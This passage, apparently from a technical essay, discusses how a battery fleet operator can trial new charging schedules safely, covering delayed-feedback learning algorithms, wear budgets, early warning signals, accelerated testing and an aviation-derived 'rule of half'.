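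If the operator tests capacity only every 90 days, a battery on the 14% schedule loses 2.7 points more than one on the 3% schedule before the first result arrives. Across the fleet of 100, this extra loss is worth about £13.6 million. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls this kind of loss a "hidden debt".

Hu and colleagues' algorithm mixes a trusted baseline with a learner that tries other actions. The learner starts with little weight, which doubles only when the results so far show that the baseline is worse by more than a threshold. The threshold includes an allowance for results that have not arrived. They prove that the expected extra loss, compared with always following the baseline, grows only with the logarithm of the total delay.

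Allowing for late results makes sense for batteries, but the algorithm would be far too slow. With one decision a day, a 90-day delay and ten possible schedules, the allowance would reach several thousand after a year. A year's decisions could show an expected advantage of at most 365 on the same scale, so the learner's weight would stay near its starting value. The guarantee also requires a baseline that tries every action some of the time, including the harmful ones.

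Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study actions whose damage may be irreparable. Their algorithm either commits to an existing policy or abstains, and it commits only near familiar conditions. They assume a limit on how fast the outcome changes with distance from those conditions (a Lipschitz bound). They prove that if all the conditions are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can both explore safely and reliably learn where committing is beneficial.

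A bound of this kind would link the wear budget to the distance measure used for boundaries. Suppose the present schedule loses 3% a year, and wear rises by at most 5.5 percentage points a year for each unit of distance. A schedule two units away could then lose up to 14% a year, so the budget would allow a 13-day trial. A schedule half a unit away could lose at most 5.75% a year, so it could be tried for 32 days. Smaller steps therefore allow longer trials, and each successful trial extends the tested domain a little.

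However, nobody knows this bound for a real battery, and it could be very large where plating begins. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, show in simulations that popular algorithms that use data to estimate which settings are safe can still break the limits. Their alternative requires the engineer to supply a Lipschitz bound.

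### Early warnings

Capacity changes slowly and is difficult to measure in service, so operators look for quantities that change sooner or are easier to measure. *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (2026) notes that batteries in the field rarely use their full voltage range, so their total capacity has to be extrapolated. A new schedule may also use a different part of the range, which can change the estimate even if the batteries have not aged. The operator should therefore run the same full charge and discharge on both groups before and after the trial.

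Sulzer and colleagues say that predicting the life of car batteries requires estimates of capacity and resistance accurate to within 5%, and ideally 2%. Even a 2% error is four times the 0.5-point wear budget, but an error that stays the same from test to test cancels out when the operator looks only at the change between tests.

Resistance is quick to measure with a short pulse of current, but it isn't a reliable substitute for capacity. *Battery Second Life* (2026), a review of tests on used batteries, lists five studies that found no correlation between the two, four that found a low or moderate one and six that found a strong one. One study is counted under both "no correlation" and "strong" because its correlation strengthened as the cells aged further. Resistance is still worth tracking, since a sudden rise is a reason to investigate.

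The voltage curve of a slow charge can reveal differences between cells before their capacities do. In the earlier example of two invented cells, one loses electrode material twice as fast as the other. After 100 cycles, both have 95% of their capacity, but the room for lithium in the negative electrode is 115% in one and 110% in the other. Comparing their voltage curves could reveal that difference about 180 cycles before their capacities separate.

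Strain and sound may also reveal changes inside a cell, though Sulzer and colleagues noted in 2021 that these measurements were not yet widely used. Strain and vibration are more direct measures for turbines, because engineers can measure the new loads within hours and use Miner's sum to estimate the damage. But a measurement protects a machine only if someone acts on it, which did not happen at Sayano-Shushenskaya. A stopping rule should therefore switch the unit back automatically or name a person with the authority to do so.

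The rule must also allow for noise. *Real-Time State-of-Health Estimation and Online Degradation Prognosis from Partial Battery Discharge* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a chosen number of health estimates fall outside a confidence band. Suppose a healthy battery has a 2.5% chance of falling below the band in any weekly check. If one low value triggers the alarm, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 73%. Requiring two in a row reduces it to about 3% if the errors are independent. A battery on a schedule that makes it lose 14% a year would lose about 0.27 percentage points during the extra week.

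Public data for checking such alarms are growing quickly. Masse collected 37 sets of field data covering 3,287 batteries and 957 faults, and 20 of these sets appeared in 2025 or 2026. However, 491 of the faults are in lead-acid batteries from solar home systems, and some sets label a vehicle "abnormal" without giving the reason. *Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind a fault in service is generally unknown. An alarm that works on these data may therefore miss damage caused by a new schedule.

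### Fast tests and late damage

A bench test sped up with heat can miss the damage that a new schedule causes. For example, suppose a new schedule charges batteries quickly on winter nights. Testing it at 45 °C would speed up film growth but make lithium plating less likely, so the schedule could pass the test and then damage batteries in winter. A few cells can be run at normal speed and temperature as a check. If their voltage curves show a different balance of lithium loss and electrode damage from those of the heated cells, the fast test is not a good guide.

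A good early result may not last. Dechent and colleagues cite several experiments that found no significant correlation between cells' early and later ageing rates. *A Transferable Physics-Informed Framework for Battery Degradation Diagnosis* (2025) explains that the usual ways of locating a knee don't give enough warning, because they need a more or less complete capacity curve. The bench cells should keep running after the field trial begins, so that they reach any knee before the cells in the field do.

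Aircraft regulators use the same idea. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) requires full-scale fatigue tests to show that widespread cracking will not occur within an aircraft's design service goal. Aircraft may enter service before the test is finished, but until then no aircraft may fly more than half the number of cycles completed on the test structure. The FAA's *WFD Final Rule*, in force since 2011, also requires a limit of validity for the engineering data that support an aircraft's maintenance programme. Operators may not fly an aircraft beyond this limit without approval for an extension.

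A battery operator could adopt the rule of half, under which field batteries may have at most half as much use on a new schedule as the bench batteries have had. If the bench runs at normal speed and the field trial starts six months later, the field batteries reach this limit after another six months. From then on, they can use the new schedule only every other day. A bench that completes twice as many cycles a day as the field batteries can stay far enough ahead in cycles, but not in calendar time.

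Even under this rule, a trial can do permanent damage. Suppose the faster-wearing invented cell is on the bench and its knee appears at about 280 cycles. A field battery of the same kind has by then completed 140 cycles on the new schedule, and the operator switches it back to the old one. It will reach 80% capacity after 660 cycles in total, instead of 800 without the trial. Its capacity at the switch is the same as if it had never been in the trial, so a wear budget based only on capacity would show no extra loss.
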